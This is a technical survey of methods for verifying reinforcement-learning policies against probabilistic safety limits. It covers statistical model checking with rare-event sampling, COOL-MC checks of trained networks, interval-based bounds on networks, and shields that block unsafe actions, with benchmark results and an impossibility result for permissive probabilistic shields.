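In the QComp 2023 comparison of long-run averages, the partial-exploration tool PET was slightly faster than Storm on a model with 119,305 states, because PET had to explore only a very small part of the model. On a consensus protocol with 104,576 states, PET took 75 minutes and Storm took 4.8 seconds.

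Some tools for partial exploration give only a lower bound on an event's probability. For a chemical system in which the event has probability 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, Ragtimer gave a lower bound of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁸. The bound is correct, but if the event were harm, no lower bound could show that the system is safe.

### Checking the parts separately

Compositional methods check the parts of a system one at a time, so the work depends on the sizes of the parts rather than on their product. Suppose an agent has a million states and a monitor that watches it has a thousand. Together they can have a billion. The developer can instead prove two claims about the separate parts:

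1. Whatever the agent does, the monitor misses an alarm with probability at most 0.001.
2. Whatever signals the monitor sends, the probability that it misses no alarm and the agent still causes harm is at most 0.002.

Every harmful run either includes a missed alarm or doesn't, so the probability of harm in the combined system is at most 0.001 + 0.002 = 0.003. Forejt and colleagues describe more general rules of this kind.

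The hard part is finding a condition to connect the two claims, here "the monitor misses no alarm". One part must be able to guarantee the condition by itself, and the condition must be enough to make the other part safe. If the agent and the monitor constantly react to each other, the only condition that works may be nearly as complicated as the monitor. The sum can also be too pessimistic because it treats every missed alarm as if it led to harm.

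### Sampling and rare events

Statistical model checking estimates the probability of harm from many simulated runs, with a statistical error that depends on the number of runs. A simulation needs only the current state in memory, so the method can handle models far too large to store. The developer has to fix the policy first, because every step of a simulation requires a specific action.

Rare events are difficult to sample. If harm has probability 10⁻⁹, a simulation will produce it about once in a billion runs. There are two main remedies:

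- **Importance sampling** makes the event more likely in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards. In the earlier example where harm takes ten steps with probability 0.01 each, its probability is 10⁻²⁰. If the simulation raises each probability to 0.5, about one run in 1,024 reaches harm. Each such run counts with a weight of (0.01/0.5)¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁷, which brings the average back to 10⁻²⁰.
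- **Importance splitting** keeps the original probabilities but copies the runs that get closer to the event. In the same example, the program could make 100 copies of a run after each successful step. On average, one of them would take the next step too.

Both methods can be very accurate. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested several tools on a network of three queues. One task was to estimate the probability that the second queue, once it has a customer, reaches six customers before it empties, which is exactly 9.23 × 10⁻¹⁰. After one minute, the tool DFTRES, which uses importance sampling, estimated 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ with an error margin of 3 × 10⁻¹³. Two tools that use splitting were also close, but with much wider margins.

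A second test on the same network was to estimate the probability that the queue reaches six customers within 565 units of time. The exact probability is 9.0 × 10⁻⁸, and after 30 minutes both splitting tools estimated 9.1 × 10⁻⁸. DFTRES estimated 1.3 × 10⁻⁸, about seven times too low, with a 95% confidence interval that ended at 1.8 × 10⁻⁸. Nothing in its output revealed the error. Its developers designed it for fault trees, in which a few unlikely failures are often enough to cause the event.

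## Experiments that check a trained policy

The models in these benchmarks leave the agent's choices open. Once a developer has trained a policy, the checker can skip the actions that this policy never takes and the states it never reaches, so a model that was too large may now fit in memory. The policy is usually a neural network that receives the state as a list of numbers and returns an action. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, present a tool of the same name that connects such networks to Storm. It builds a Markov chain as follows:

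1. Run the network on the initial state to get an action.
2. Look up in the model where this action can lead, and add those states and their probabilities to the chain.
3. Do the same for every new state until no new ones appear.
4. Let Storm check the property on the finished chain.

Researchers call the result the induced Markov chain. In the running example, if the network picks "careful" in "work", the chain contains only "work" and "done", and the tool never builds the "harm" state. If it picks "fast", the chain contains all three states.

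COOL-MC runs the network without analysing its weights, so it can handle any number of layers and also works for unusual policies. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) applies the method to quantum circuits, and *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies it to language models. But the method requires finitely many states and actions, and a policy without memory.

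The table shows some of the results that Gross and colleagues obtained on a laptop with 8 GB of memory.

| Environment | States, full MDP | Transitions, full MDP | States, chain | Transitions, chain | Building (s) | Checking (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 17 | 152 | 14 | 34 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Taxi | 8,576 | 39,608 | 252 | 507 | 4.8 | 0 |
| James Bond | 172,032 | 3,182,592 | 159,744 | 1,105,920 | 1,997 | 0.28 |
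| Collision Avoidance, 10 × 10 | 1,077,628 | 118,595,768 | 1,000,000 | 29,256,683 | 3,106 | 226 |
| Collision Avoidance, 12 × 12 | 3,148,444 | 359,797,152 | 2,985,984 | 89,198,366 | 6,619 | failed |

The taxi has to deliver passengers without running out of fuel. Its policy visits only 3% of the states, completes two jobs with probability one and never runs out of fuel. In Collision Avoidance, an agent has to stay clear of two moving obstacles. The chain induced by the policy has 100³ states, one for each way to place the agent and the obstacles on 100 squares, so every arrangement is reachable under the policy. However, the chain has only a quarter of the full model's transitions. This reduction made it possible to check the 10 × 10 grid, where Storm ran out of memory on the full model, but on the 12 × 12 grid even the chain was too large. Fixing the policy helps most when the agent's choices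 determine which states are reached. It helps much less when most of the movement is random, and state-space explosion then returns at a slightly larger problem size.

### Policies that choose at random

Many training methods, including proximal policy optimisation (PPO), produce a network that gives a probability for each action. The 2022 version of COOL-MC treated such a policy as if it always took its most likely action, which can hide a risk. If a network in the running example chose "careful" with probability 0.51 and "fast" with probability 0.49, the tool would calculate a harm probability of 0 because it would assume the network always chose "careful".

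Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, remove the shortcut by keeping every action that has a positive probability and weighting its transitions by that probability. For this network, one step leads from "work" to "harm" with probability 0.49 × 0.01 = 0.0049 and back to "work" with probability 0.51 × 0.5 + 0.49 × 0.1 = 0.304. The probability of ever reaching harm is therefore 0.0049/(1 − 0.304), or about 0.0070.

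The experiments compared three approaches on simplified versions of known games. In Freeway, a chicken crosses a busy road. In Crazy Climber, a player climbs a wall while objects fall.

| Property | Most likely action only | Actual policy | Full MDP, maximum over all policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cross the road | 0.7 (2.5 s) | 0.7 (11 s) | 1.0 (0.06 s) |
| Crazy Climber: ever collide | 0.0 (146 s) | 1.0 (1,313 s) | 1.0 (0.4 s) |
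| Avoidance: collide within 100 steps | 0.84 (1.5 s) | 0.84 (1,325 s) | 1.0 (2.0 s) |

In Crazy Climber, the shortcut gives the opposite of the correct answer. The property has no deadline, so even a small chance of a bad move can make an eventual collision certain.

The full MDP took far less time because Storm could build it without running the network, but its maximums don't describe this particular agent. Gross and Spieker argue that the full model runs out of memory sooner than the policy's chain. Judging by their own figures, though, the chain's advantage seems modest for policies that give every action some probability. In all three games, the actual policy reached every state of the full model, and its chain had only 29% to 42% fewer transitions.

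### Faults that the reward does not show

A developer can use the induced chain to answer questions that the reward did not cover. Gross (2026), in a case study also titled *COOL-MC*, trained a network with four layers of 512 neurons to maintain three bridges for 20 years on a limited budget. Each year, the network chooses between doing nothing, minor maintenance, major maintenance and replacement for each bridge. The induced chain has 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions, while the full model has 156,579 states and 50.9 million transitions. The check took 51 seconds.

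The probability that a bridge fails under the trained policy was 3.55%. Storm also checked the full model, in which the best policy has a failure probability of zero. In a case this small, the developer would do better to use the policy that Storm computes. Training makes more sense for a larger set of bridges, where the full model no longer fits in memory, but then the developer can't compute the optimum, so they won't know how far the network falls short of it.

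Gross then changed the network's inputs without changing the bridges. When the network always received a year from the last four-year budget period, the failure probability rose to 7.5%. This suggests that the network has learned to neglect maintenance near the end, because the reward ignores anything that happens after year 20, even though real bridges would still be in use. Rounding the condition of the first bridge to three levels made almost no difference, so this policy doesn't need precise inspections of that bridge.

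Gross and colleagues had used a related method for a taxi whose fuel gauge can't distinguish between levels 8, 9 and 10. When the fuel is at one of these levels, they let the policy take any action it would take at any of the three. This turns the chain back into a small MDP, whose minimum and maximum probabilities give the best and worst cases under the faulty gauge.

The transition probabilities in the bridge model are artificial, so the 3.55% figure does not describe real bridges. It also does not describe PPO in general, because Gross checked a network from a single training run and another run could produce a better or worse policy.

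A second study, Gross's *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026), bases its model on about 17,000 records of real patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model sorts patients' conditions into 716 groups and offers 25 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. The probability of survival ranges from 0.633 to 0.8751, depending on the policy. The trained network reached 0.8751. This is unsurprising because it first imitated Storm's optimal policy, and a shield then replaced every suboptimal action during further training.

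The network nevertheless relied mainly on the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours, which was the most important input in 93.4% of the states. Gross suspects that the network learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. This does no harm in the model, but it might harm real patients. The check also runs the network only on each group's average measurements. A real patient's measurements will differ from that average, and the network might then choose another treatment.

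### Checking regions instead of points

A state that includes a position or a speed can take infinitely many values, so no tool can run the network on all of them. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) therefore groups states into boxes. A box gives a range for each variable, such as an angle between 0.1 and 0.2 and a speed between −0.5 and 0. Each box becomes one state of a finite MDP.

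The program first has to find out which action the network takes in a box. It computes a lower and an upper bound on the network's output, and splits the box if the bounds don't settle the question. Suppose a network brakes whenever its output is positive, and for a distance x between 0 and 1 the output is

max(x, 0) − max(2x − 1, 0) + 0.3.

The true output is always between 0.3 and 0.8, so the network always brakes. A program that bounds each term separately gets a range from −0.7 to 1.3, which is too wide to prove this, so it splits the range of x at 0.5. For the lower half, the output bounds are 0.3 to 0.8, so the network brakes there. For the upper half, they are −0.2 to 1.3, so the program splits that half again and gets bounds of 0.3 to 1.05 and 0.05 to 0.8. After two splits, the program has proved that the network brakes at all of the infinitely many distances. Bacci and Parker use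 tighter bounds than these, but they split boxes in the same way.

Next, the program computes a box that contains every state the action could lead to. If the box overlaps with a failure state, the program counts it as a failure. The randomness comes from faults in the controller, which carries out an action twice with probability 0.2. The choices in this MDP represent the unknown position of the real state within its box, not decisions by the agent. The maximum probability of failure over all choices is therefore an upper bound on the probability of failure from any starting point in the box.

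Bacci and Parker tested this on two standard control tasks, keeping a pendulum upright and balancing a pole on a moving cart. The networks had three layers of 64 neurons. For the pendulum, the method proved that failure is impossible within seven steps from a large part of the starting region, but training episodes could last 1,000 steps. Even for seven steps, the pendulum needed about 225,000 boxes and 50 minutes. The cart needed about 75,000 boxes and 30 minutes.

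### From bounds on the network to ranges of probabilities

In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Bacci and Parker extend the method to networks that choose actions probabilistically. Such a network may brake with different probabilities at different points in the same box, so each transition gets a range of probabilities. The result is an interval MDP. Its ranges come from grouping states, whereas in other uses they come from limited data.

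To find a range, an optimisation program computes the smallest and largest values of the network's raw outputs within the box. Suppose the raw output is between 1 and 2 for "brake" and between 0 and 1 for "coast". The network converts raw outputs b and c into a braking probability of eᵇ/(eᵇ + eᶜ). This probability is lowest, at 0.5, when b = 1 and c = 1, and highest, at 0.88, when b = 2 and c = 0. If the range is wider than a chosen limit, the program splits the box.

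The tightness of the final bound depends heavily on the settings. Bacci and Parker tried rectangles and octagons, different limits on the width of the ranges, and an option that saves time by merging a region into an earlier one that contains it. The table shows some of their results.

| Task | Steps | Settings | Upper bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 20 | rectangles, merging | 0.63 | 30 |
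| Bouncing ball | 20 | rectangles, no merging | 0.006 | 91 |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | octagons, merging | 0 | 33 |
| Cruise control | 7 | rectangles, wide ranges, merging | 0.62 | 29 |
| Cruise control | 7 | octagons, narrower ranges, no merging | 0.031 | 152 |
| Inverted pendulum | 6 | rectangles, wide ranges, no merging | 0.057 | 69 |

The three results for the ball use the same task and starting region. With octagons, the analysis proves that the policy can't fail within 20 steps, but one of the other settings gives an upper bound of 0.63 on the probability of failure. A high bound may therefore reflect the shape of the regions more than the policy. For cruise control, we know only that the true probability of failure is at most 0.031.

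These networks had two layers of 32 or 64 neurons, so they had fewer than 5,000 weights. The bridge network has about 800,000. Gross and Spieker point out that such methods scale poorly with the number of layers and neurons because they must analyze the network's internals. COOL-MC avoids this problem, but only by excluding continuous states.

### Single decisions and whole runs

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, July 2026) shows that most mature tools check only a single decision, for example whether a robot with an obstacle straight ahead could ever choose "forward" if its sensors are slightly off. These checks require no model of the environment, but a policy can pass them at each step and still cause harm through small errors that build up over a long run.

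The survey also separates sound methods, whose proofs cover every input in a region, from probabilistic ones, which accept a small chance of error and can be much faster. On a network for avoiding aircraft collisions, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to find all the inputs that lead to an unsafe action. A probabilistic method called RF-ProVe found 90.5% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. This result is very useful for debugging, but it doesn't show that the network is safe on all other inputs, because they include the other 9.5% of the unsafe region.

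Marzari and colleagues found no standard benchmarks for checking whole runs, so nobody can yet rank these methods the way QComp compares model checkers. They also list several unsolved problems, including long runs with rare failures, environments that differ from the model, and policies with memory. A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, may act differently in the same state depending on what happened before. A proof then has to cover every memory content that a real history could produce, but existing methods often include impossible ones, which makes their bounds too pessimistic. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, are even harder to verify because they take in histories of varying length and their calculations don't fit the piecewise-linear form that many tools assume.

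### When the weights or the model change

Checking an induced chain gives a number that is correct, up to Storm's numerical error, for one fixed network in one model. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, November 2026) shows how easily that number can change. Two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, wrote the weights of small networks directly as numbers, without training the networks. They worked from a description of the environment, its formal model and the property to satisfy. COOL-MC and Storm then computed each network's probability of success and compared it with the best any policy could achieve.

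| Environment | States | Best achievable probability | Runs that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake: reach the goal | 17 | 0.822 | 6 of 6 |
| Taxi: complete two jobs | 8,560 | 1 | 6 of 6 |
| Stock market: grow capital from 5 to 50 | 14,551 | 1 | 6 of 6 |

All 18 networks reached the optimum in their first version. This is weak evidence about how well language models can write weights in general, because each language model had only three runs per environment and may have seen the public benchmarks in training. The probabilities for these 18 networks are reliable however the weights were produced.

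Two of the taxi networks chose an optimal action in only 39% of the states and still completed both jobs with probability one, because the states where they made mistakes didn't affect the outcome. In a further experiment, the taxi also had to avoid carrying a passenger when it had fewer than four units of fuel. One network met this requirement with probability one, although it chose optimally in only 37.9% of the states. The language model then edited the weights to correct the mistakes. This raised the share of optimal choices to 98.4% but reduced the probability of meeting the requirement to zero, so a developer who looked only at the share of optimal choices would have replaced a safe network with an unsafe one.

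Storm's result revealed the problem, and one more edit fixed it. Further training also invalidates earlier results, so the developer has to repeat the check. Repeating it is practical for small models, and the bridge network's check took less than a minute. Gross and colleagues designed COOL-MC to run checks at any stage of training.

The result can also fail to carry over when the task changes but the weights stay the same. Gross took the six networks that completed two taxi jobs with probability one and checked them on three jobs. Four completed the third job with probability one, and the other two completed it with probability zero. The two-job model ends after the second delivery, so checking it never ran the networks in the states where these two fail.

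## Experiments with shields that block unsafe actions

A shield sits between an agent and its environment and blocks or replaces actions that are unsafe according to a model. The agent can then learn by trial and error without carrying out those actions. The developer computes the shield from the model and a property, without using the agent's network, so the shield can provide a guarantee that still holds after retraining, whereas a check of a trained policy is valid only until the weights change.

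### Computing an absolute shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, developed shields that rule out harm altogether. In one of their examples, an agent controls the inflow valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank and learns to save energy. Each second, 1 to 2 litres flow in if the valve is open, and 0 to 1 litres flow out whether it is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch.

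The developer describes the property and the environment as two small automata. The second one is an abstraction, which gives the possible changes in the water level but not their probabilities. A program combines the automata into a game in which the environment chooses the flows and the agent chooses the valve position. For the tank, the game has 602 states. The program then finds the states from which the agent can't guarantee safety:

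1. Mark every state that violates the property.
2. Mark every state in which each available action might lead to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing new to mark.

The shield allows an action only if it can't lead to a marked state. For example, the program marks the state where the tank holds 97 litres and the valve opened a second ago. The tank isn't overflowing yet, but the valve has to stay open for two more seconds, and up to 4 litres could flow in. The shield also stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since three seconds could add 6 litres, and from closing it when the tank holds less than 4 litres, since 3 litres could flow out before the valve can open again.

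This shield is safe because the run starts in an unmarked state and every allowed action leads to another unmarked state. It always leaves the agent at least one action, because the program would have marked any state where that might not be possible. It also restricts the agent as little as possible. A blocked action could lead to a marked state, from which the environment could cause a violation whatever the agent did. In some environment that fits the abstraction, this would happen with positive probability, so no shield that is safe in all such environments could allow the action.

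The shield guarantees safety only in environments that fit the abstraction. If a leak that the abstraction doesn't allow for drained 5 litres per second, the real tank could run dry with the shield in place. Alshiekh and colleagues count any behaviour outside the abstraction as a win for the agent, because the shield isn't required to work there.

A shield can act at two points:

- **Before the choice**, it gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. The learning algorithm has to support such lists.
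- **After the choice**, it lets a safe action through and replaces an unsafe one. This also works for a finished policy that nobody can retrain. The agent can submit a ranking of several actions, and the shield then carries out the first safe one.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and the Atari game Seaquest. Computing the shields for the first three took at most two seconds each. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In Seaquest, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, without changing the agent's score. In one of the grid worlds, the unshielded agent, which received a large penalty for unsafe actions, never reached the maximum reward.

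### Thresholds for single actions

Absolute safety is often impossible. On a slippery floor, every action may carry some risk of a fall, and an absolute shield would then have nothing to allow. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore let the agent take limited risks. Their shield computes the risk of each action, assuming the safest policy afterwards. It allows an action if

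δ × (risk of the action) ≤ (lowest risk of any action in this state),

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, the agent may take actions with up to twice the lowest risk. With δ = 1 it may take only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it may take any. At least one action is always available, because the safest one always passes.

Jansen and colleagues tested a shield on Pac-Man, where the player collects dots in a maze and must avoid ghosts. A full model of the maze would have about 10⁵⁰ states, mainly because it records which dots are left. The dots don't affect whether a ghost catches the player, so the shield uses a model without them, which has about 10¹² states. The program checks this model in pieces of about a million states, looking ten steps ahead. The table gives the share of games won during 300 training episodes.

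| Maze | Ghosts | Won without shield | Won with shield | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | 10 minutes |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | 18 minutes |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | 1 hour |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | 5.5 hours |

In the largest maze, the shield raised the average score from −129 to 340, but the player still never won. The shield looked ten steps ahead, which wasn't enough to keep several ghosts from surrounding the player. The program also computes the risk from each ghost separately and then combines the results. This can underestimate the danger, because the best escape from one ghost may lead straight to another.

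A more basic problem, as with repeated "fast" attempts, is that the shield doesn't enforce the safe behaviour its risk calculation assumes. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices may cause harm with high probability. An example adapted from *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows how. A robot passes two junctions and then crosses a bridge, where it comes to harm with probability 0.1. At each junction it can take a safe road or a short cut that also causes harm with probability 0.1. The developer wants the total probability of harm to be at most 0.2.

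| Route | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
| Safe road at both junctions | 0.1 |
| One short cut | 0.19 |
| Two short cuts | 0.271 |

At either junction, the short cut has a risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 and the safe road has a risk of 0.1. A shield with δ = 0.5 therefore allows the short cut both times, and the robot exceeds the limit. With 20 junctions instead of two, the same shield would let the probability of harm reach 0.89.

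Making the threshold stricter doesn't solve the problem, because a shield that blocks every shortcut also blocks robots that take only one, which is within the limit. Whether the second shortcut is acceptable depends on whether the robot took the first, so a shield for probabilistic safety needs to keep track of the run so far.

### No shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Heck and colleagues consider two requirements for a shield with a limit on the probability of harm. It should turn every policy into one that respects the limit, and it should leave unchanged every policy that already does. For a limit of zero, the absolute shield meets both requirements. For every limit strictly between 0 and 1, they prove that there is an MDP with five states in which no shield, even one with perfect memory of the run, meets both.

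In the paper's example for a limit of 0.5, with the names changed here, an agent goes to one of two sites, each with probability 0.5. At either site it can be careful, which is harmless, or reckless, which always causes harm. The five states are the start, the two sites, "harm" and "done".

| Policy | At site 1 | At site 2 | Probability of harm | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | careful | careful | 0 | yes |
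| B | reckless | careful | 0.5 | yes |
| C | careful | reckless | 0.5 | yes |
| D | reckless | reckless | 1 | no |

Suppose a shield that meets both requirements is applied to policy D. If the agent arrives at site 1, it proposes the reckless action. Policy B would have produced the same run and proposal, and the shield must leave policy B unchanged, so it has to allow the action. If the agent arrives at site 2, the same argument applies with policy C, so the shield has to allow the reckless action there too. The shield therefore leaves policy D unchanged, and policy D causes harm with probability 1, which contradicts the first requirement.

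The same idea works for other limits. For a limit of 0.01, one can send the agent to each site with probability 0.01 and otherwise let it finish immediately. Being reckless at one site then causes harm with probability 0.01, and being reckless at both causes it with probability 0.02. For limits above 0.5, one can add a chance of harm at the start.

More computing power wouldn't help, because the shield lacks information about what the agent would have done at the other site. Absolute safety doesn't require this information. A policy breaks the rule "never cause harm" if any possible run reaches harm, so the shield can check each action by what could follow from the current state. A formula such as P≤0.5 [F harm] instead limits the total probability of all harmful runs, including those that didn't occur, and the shield observes only one run in each execution.

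The theorem doesn't apply to a developer who can inspect the whole policy in advance. Such a developer could check the induced Markov chain, accept policies A, B and C, and reject D. But they would have to repeat the check after every change to the policy, which the shield was meant to avoid. The conflict also doesn't arise in models where even the worst policy stays within the limit, because a shield that allows everything then meets both requirements.

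### Assuming the best or the worst about other runs

Since no shield can meet both requirements in every model, Heck and colleagues propose several that keep one of them and weaken the other. Their optimistic shield assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible on all runs other than the one it is on. It gives the agent a risk budget, equal to the limit minus the lowest achievable probability of harm. Each choice costs

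(probability of reaching this point) × (risk of the choice − lowest risk in this state).

Once a choice would exceed the budget, the shield allows only the safest actions.

For the robot, the budget is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The first short cut uses 0.19 − 0.1 = 0.09, so the shield allows it. The robot survives to the second junction with probability 0.9, so another short cut would use 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081. That would bring the total to 0.171, which is over budget, so the shield blocks it. If the robot takes the safe road first, the second short cut uses only 0.09 and the shield allows it. The robot can therefore take either short cut but not both, as the developer wanted.

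The optimistic shield fails to enforce the limit in the example with two sites. Being reckless at either site uses 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is the whole budget. The shield allows this at both sites because it tracks the budget separately for each run, so policy D still causes harm with probability 1. The optimistic shield never interferes with a policy that respects the limit, but it guarantees only that the choices on the current run are consistent with some safe policy.

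The pessimistic shield assumes the worst about all other runs, so it allows an agent to take risks only after the agent has made choices that lower the worst-case probability of harm. For the robot, this probability starts at 0.271 and must fall to the limit of 0.2 or below. Taking the safe road at the first junction lowers it to 0.19, so the shield then allows the short cut at the second junction. The shield blocks a short cut at the first junction, even for a robot that would take the safe road afterwards. In the example with two sites, it blocks the reckless action at both. The pessimistic shield always keeps the probability of harm within the limit, but it can block many policies that were already safe.

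### Building a shield from the agent's behaviour

A safe shield can be less strict than the pessimistic one. In the example with two sites, it could let the agent be reckless at one site but not the other. It could also divide the risk, for instance by letting the agent be reckless with probability up to 0.3 at site 1 and up to 0.7 at site 2. Heck and colleagues call such shields saturated, because they can't allow any more policies without becoming unsafe. Every finite MDP has saturated shields, but there are usually many of them, and a developer would want one that suits the agent.

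The offline shield approaches a saturated one by using a log of the agent's attempted actions. It starts by allowing only the safest actions, then goes through the log entry by entry. For each entry, it calculates the highest probability of harm that any policy could cause if the shield also allowed that choice, and it allows the choice only if this probability is within the limit. The final shield depends on the order of the log. If the first entry is a reckless action at site 1, the shield allows it and then has to block the reckless action at site 2 permanently.

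The online shield needs no log. It starts by allowing only the safest actions and reviews the agent's proposals after each episode, so it blocks a new risky choice the first time and may allow it from the next episode on. Updating the shield during an episode would be unsafe, though it may seem more convenient. An agent would get permission to be reckless at site 1 when it arrived there, and likewise at site 2. Each permission would look safe by itself, but together they would let policy D through unchanged.

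Heck and colleagues also try a memoryless version, which makes one decision per state regardless of the history. It needs less data, because each decision applies to every run that reaches the state.

### How much risk remains, and how much the shields block

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on four models: a slippery corridor with 15 states, a power-management system with 797 states, and two drone-delivery models with 1,859 and about 87,000 states. They used a greedy agent that ignores safety, a timid agent trained to prefer safe actions, and an agent that chooses at random. With three limits for each model, this gives 36 combinations.

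They compared their shields with the absolute shield and with an additive threshold shield, which uses the difference between an action's risk and the lowest risk instead of the ratio. The original ratio rule made no difference here because in all four models some policy avoids harm entirely. The lowest risk along that policy's path is therefore zero, so any positive δ blocks every risky action there.

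The next table shows results for the greedy agent in the power-management model, where the goal is to serve as many requests as possible before the battery runs out. Without a shield, the agent's probability of reaching a bad state was 0.479. Each cell gives this probability with the shield, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

| Shield | Limit 0.01 | Limit 0.05 | Limit 0.2 |
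|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 0 (77.1%) | 0 (77.1%) | 0 (77.1%) |
| Pessimistic | 0 (76.7%) | 0 (76.7%) | 0 (76.7%) |
| Additive threshold | 0.479 (100%) | 0.479 (100%) | 0.479 (100%) |
| Optimistic | 0.165 (100%) | 0.161 (100%) | 0.165 (100%) |
| Online | 0.010 (79.0%) | 0.047 (83.9%) | 0.062 (87.0%) |
| Offline | 0.010 (79.2%) | 0.050 (84.8%) | 0.097 (90.8%) |
| Memoryless | 0.009 (79.4%) | 0.044 (84.4%) | 0.155 (92.4%) |

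The additive shield never intervened, even with a limit of 0.01. Each of the agent's actions was only slightly riskier than the safest one, but together they led to a bad state almost half the time. The online, offline and memoryless shields all kept the agent within the limit and still allowed more of its choices than the absolute shield did.

The figures for the optimistic and online shields come from simulated episodes of 50 steps, whereas Storm computed most of the others. The simulations missed any harm after step 50, which probably explains why the optimistic shield appeared to reduce the risk to about 0.165 even though it allowed every action. The online shield's figures may be too low for the same reason, but its guarantee comes from a proof rather than from these simulations.

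The shields' effect varied widely between models. The next table shows results for the greedy agent with a limit of 0.2 in all four models. The last two columns give decisions per second on one processor core, including the simulation.

| Model | Risk without shield | Allowed by absolute shield | Allowed by additive shield (risk) | Allowed by online shield (risk) | Decisions per second, absolute | Decisions per second, online |
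|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.125 | 2.0% | 73.5% (0.125) | 93.6% (0.125) | 2,700 | 1,800 |
| Power management | 0.479 | 77.1% | 100% (0.479) | 87.0% (0.062) | 2,900 | 1,600 |
| Small drone model | 0.240 | 20.7% | 100% (0.240) | 53.8% (0.160) | 2,700 | 700 |
| Large drone model | 0.912 | 16.0% | 91.5% (0.139) | 73.3% (0.197) | 2,200 | 900 |

In the corridor, the absolute shield blocked 98% of the greedy agent's choices, although the agent's risk was already within the limit. The online shield blocked only 6.4%. In the large drone model, the additive shield allowed more choices than the online one and also stayed within the limit. But the additive shield exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations tested, and a developer can find out whether it stays within the limit only by checking the shielded agent afterwards.

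A shield's memory of the run often affected its performance. In the small drone model, the memoryless shield allowed only 23.9% of the greedy agent's choices at a limit of 0.2, compared with 65.6% for the offline shield. In the power-management model, the memoryless shield did slightly better than the offline shield, perhaps because it could learn from less data.

The online shield was slower than the absolute one, but a decision still took less than 1.5 milliseconds on average. With episodes of 200 steps, the slowest case took less than 4 milliseconds. The extra memory never exceeded 500 MB. The offline shields used a million steps of the agent's behaviour, but in most models 40,000 steps were enough to get close to the final share of allowed choices. These requirements seem acceptable for models of this size.

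All these guarantees assume that the probabilities in the model are right. If the developer estimated them from data, the shield's limit holds only if it allows for the estimation error. The limit also applies to one episode at a time, so the total risk grows with the number of episodes.

### Violations during training

Accumulated risk matters especially in training, which can involve many thousands of episodes. Pranger and Könighofer studied this with MiniGridSafe, a library of small grid worlds with slippery tiles and moving opponents. The library automatically translates each world into a model for the checker. They trained agents with and without shields and averaged the results over five runs.

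In the first world, the agent has to reach a goal without slipping into lava. On slippery tiles, it slides north or south, depending on the tile's tilt, with probability 0.1. Pranger and Könighofer used two shields, which block any action with a risk above 0.01 and 0.001 respectively. With either shield, the agent earned a high reward early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

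The agent can still fall with a shield, because the threshold applies to each action and the agent takes many actions. The shield also has to allow the least risky action when none meets the threshold.

In the second world, an opponent patrols the grid and tries to catch the agent. Pranger and Könighofer used a threshold of zero and computed the shield as a game against the worst possible opponent. With the shield, the agent quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided the opponent. Without it, the agent never found a good way to avoid being caught, and its reward stayed low. Because the threshold is zero, checking each action is enough, so this shield has none of the problems with accumulated risk.

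These experiments test shields only with a correct model, since the model and the training environment come from the same description. The tool works only for small models because it lists every state explicitly.

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) used a two-player version of the game Snake to test whether a shield can be safely removed after training. Shields improved the agents' performance during training in every case. But in most of the experiments, agents trained with a shield were less safe without it than agents that had never had one.

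An agent behind a shield never experiences the consequences of unsafe actions, so it has no reason to learn to avoid them. Könighofer and colleagues penalized the agent for each blocked action, but this didn't reliably teach it to avoid unsafe ones. The shield therefore has to stay in place when the agent is in use. If the shield fails or someone switches it off, the agent may be more dangerous than one that trained without a shield.

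Könighofer and colleagues also avoid computing the whole shield in advance. While the agent moves towards its next decision, their program builds a model of the next few steps and computes the risk of each action. This makes shields possible in environments that are too large to analyse completely or that change over time. But the program has no guaranteed maximum running time, so the agent must be able to wait for the result. And because the model covers only a limited number of steps, the agent may end up in a position where every action is dangerous.

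### Explaining why a shield blocked an action

A shield is usually a table that lists the allowed actions for every state, without reasons. An operator who sees it block an action can't easily tell whether the block makes sense or results from a mistake in the model. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) replaces the table with small decision trees at three levels.

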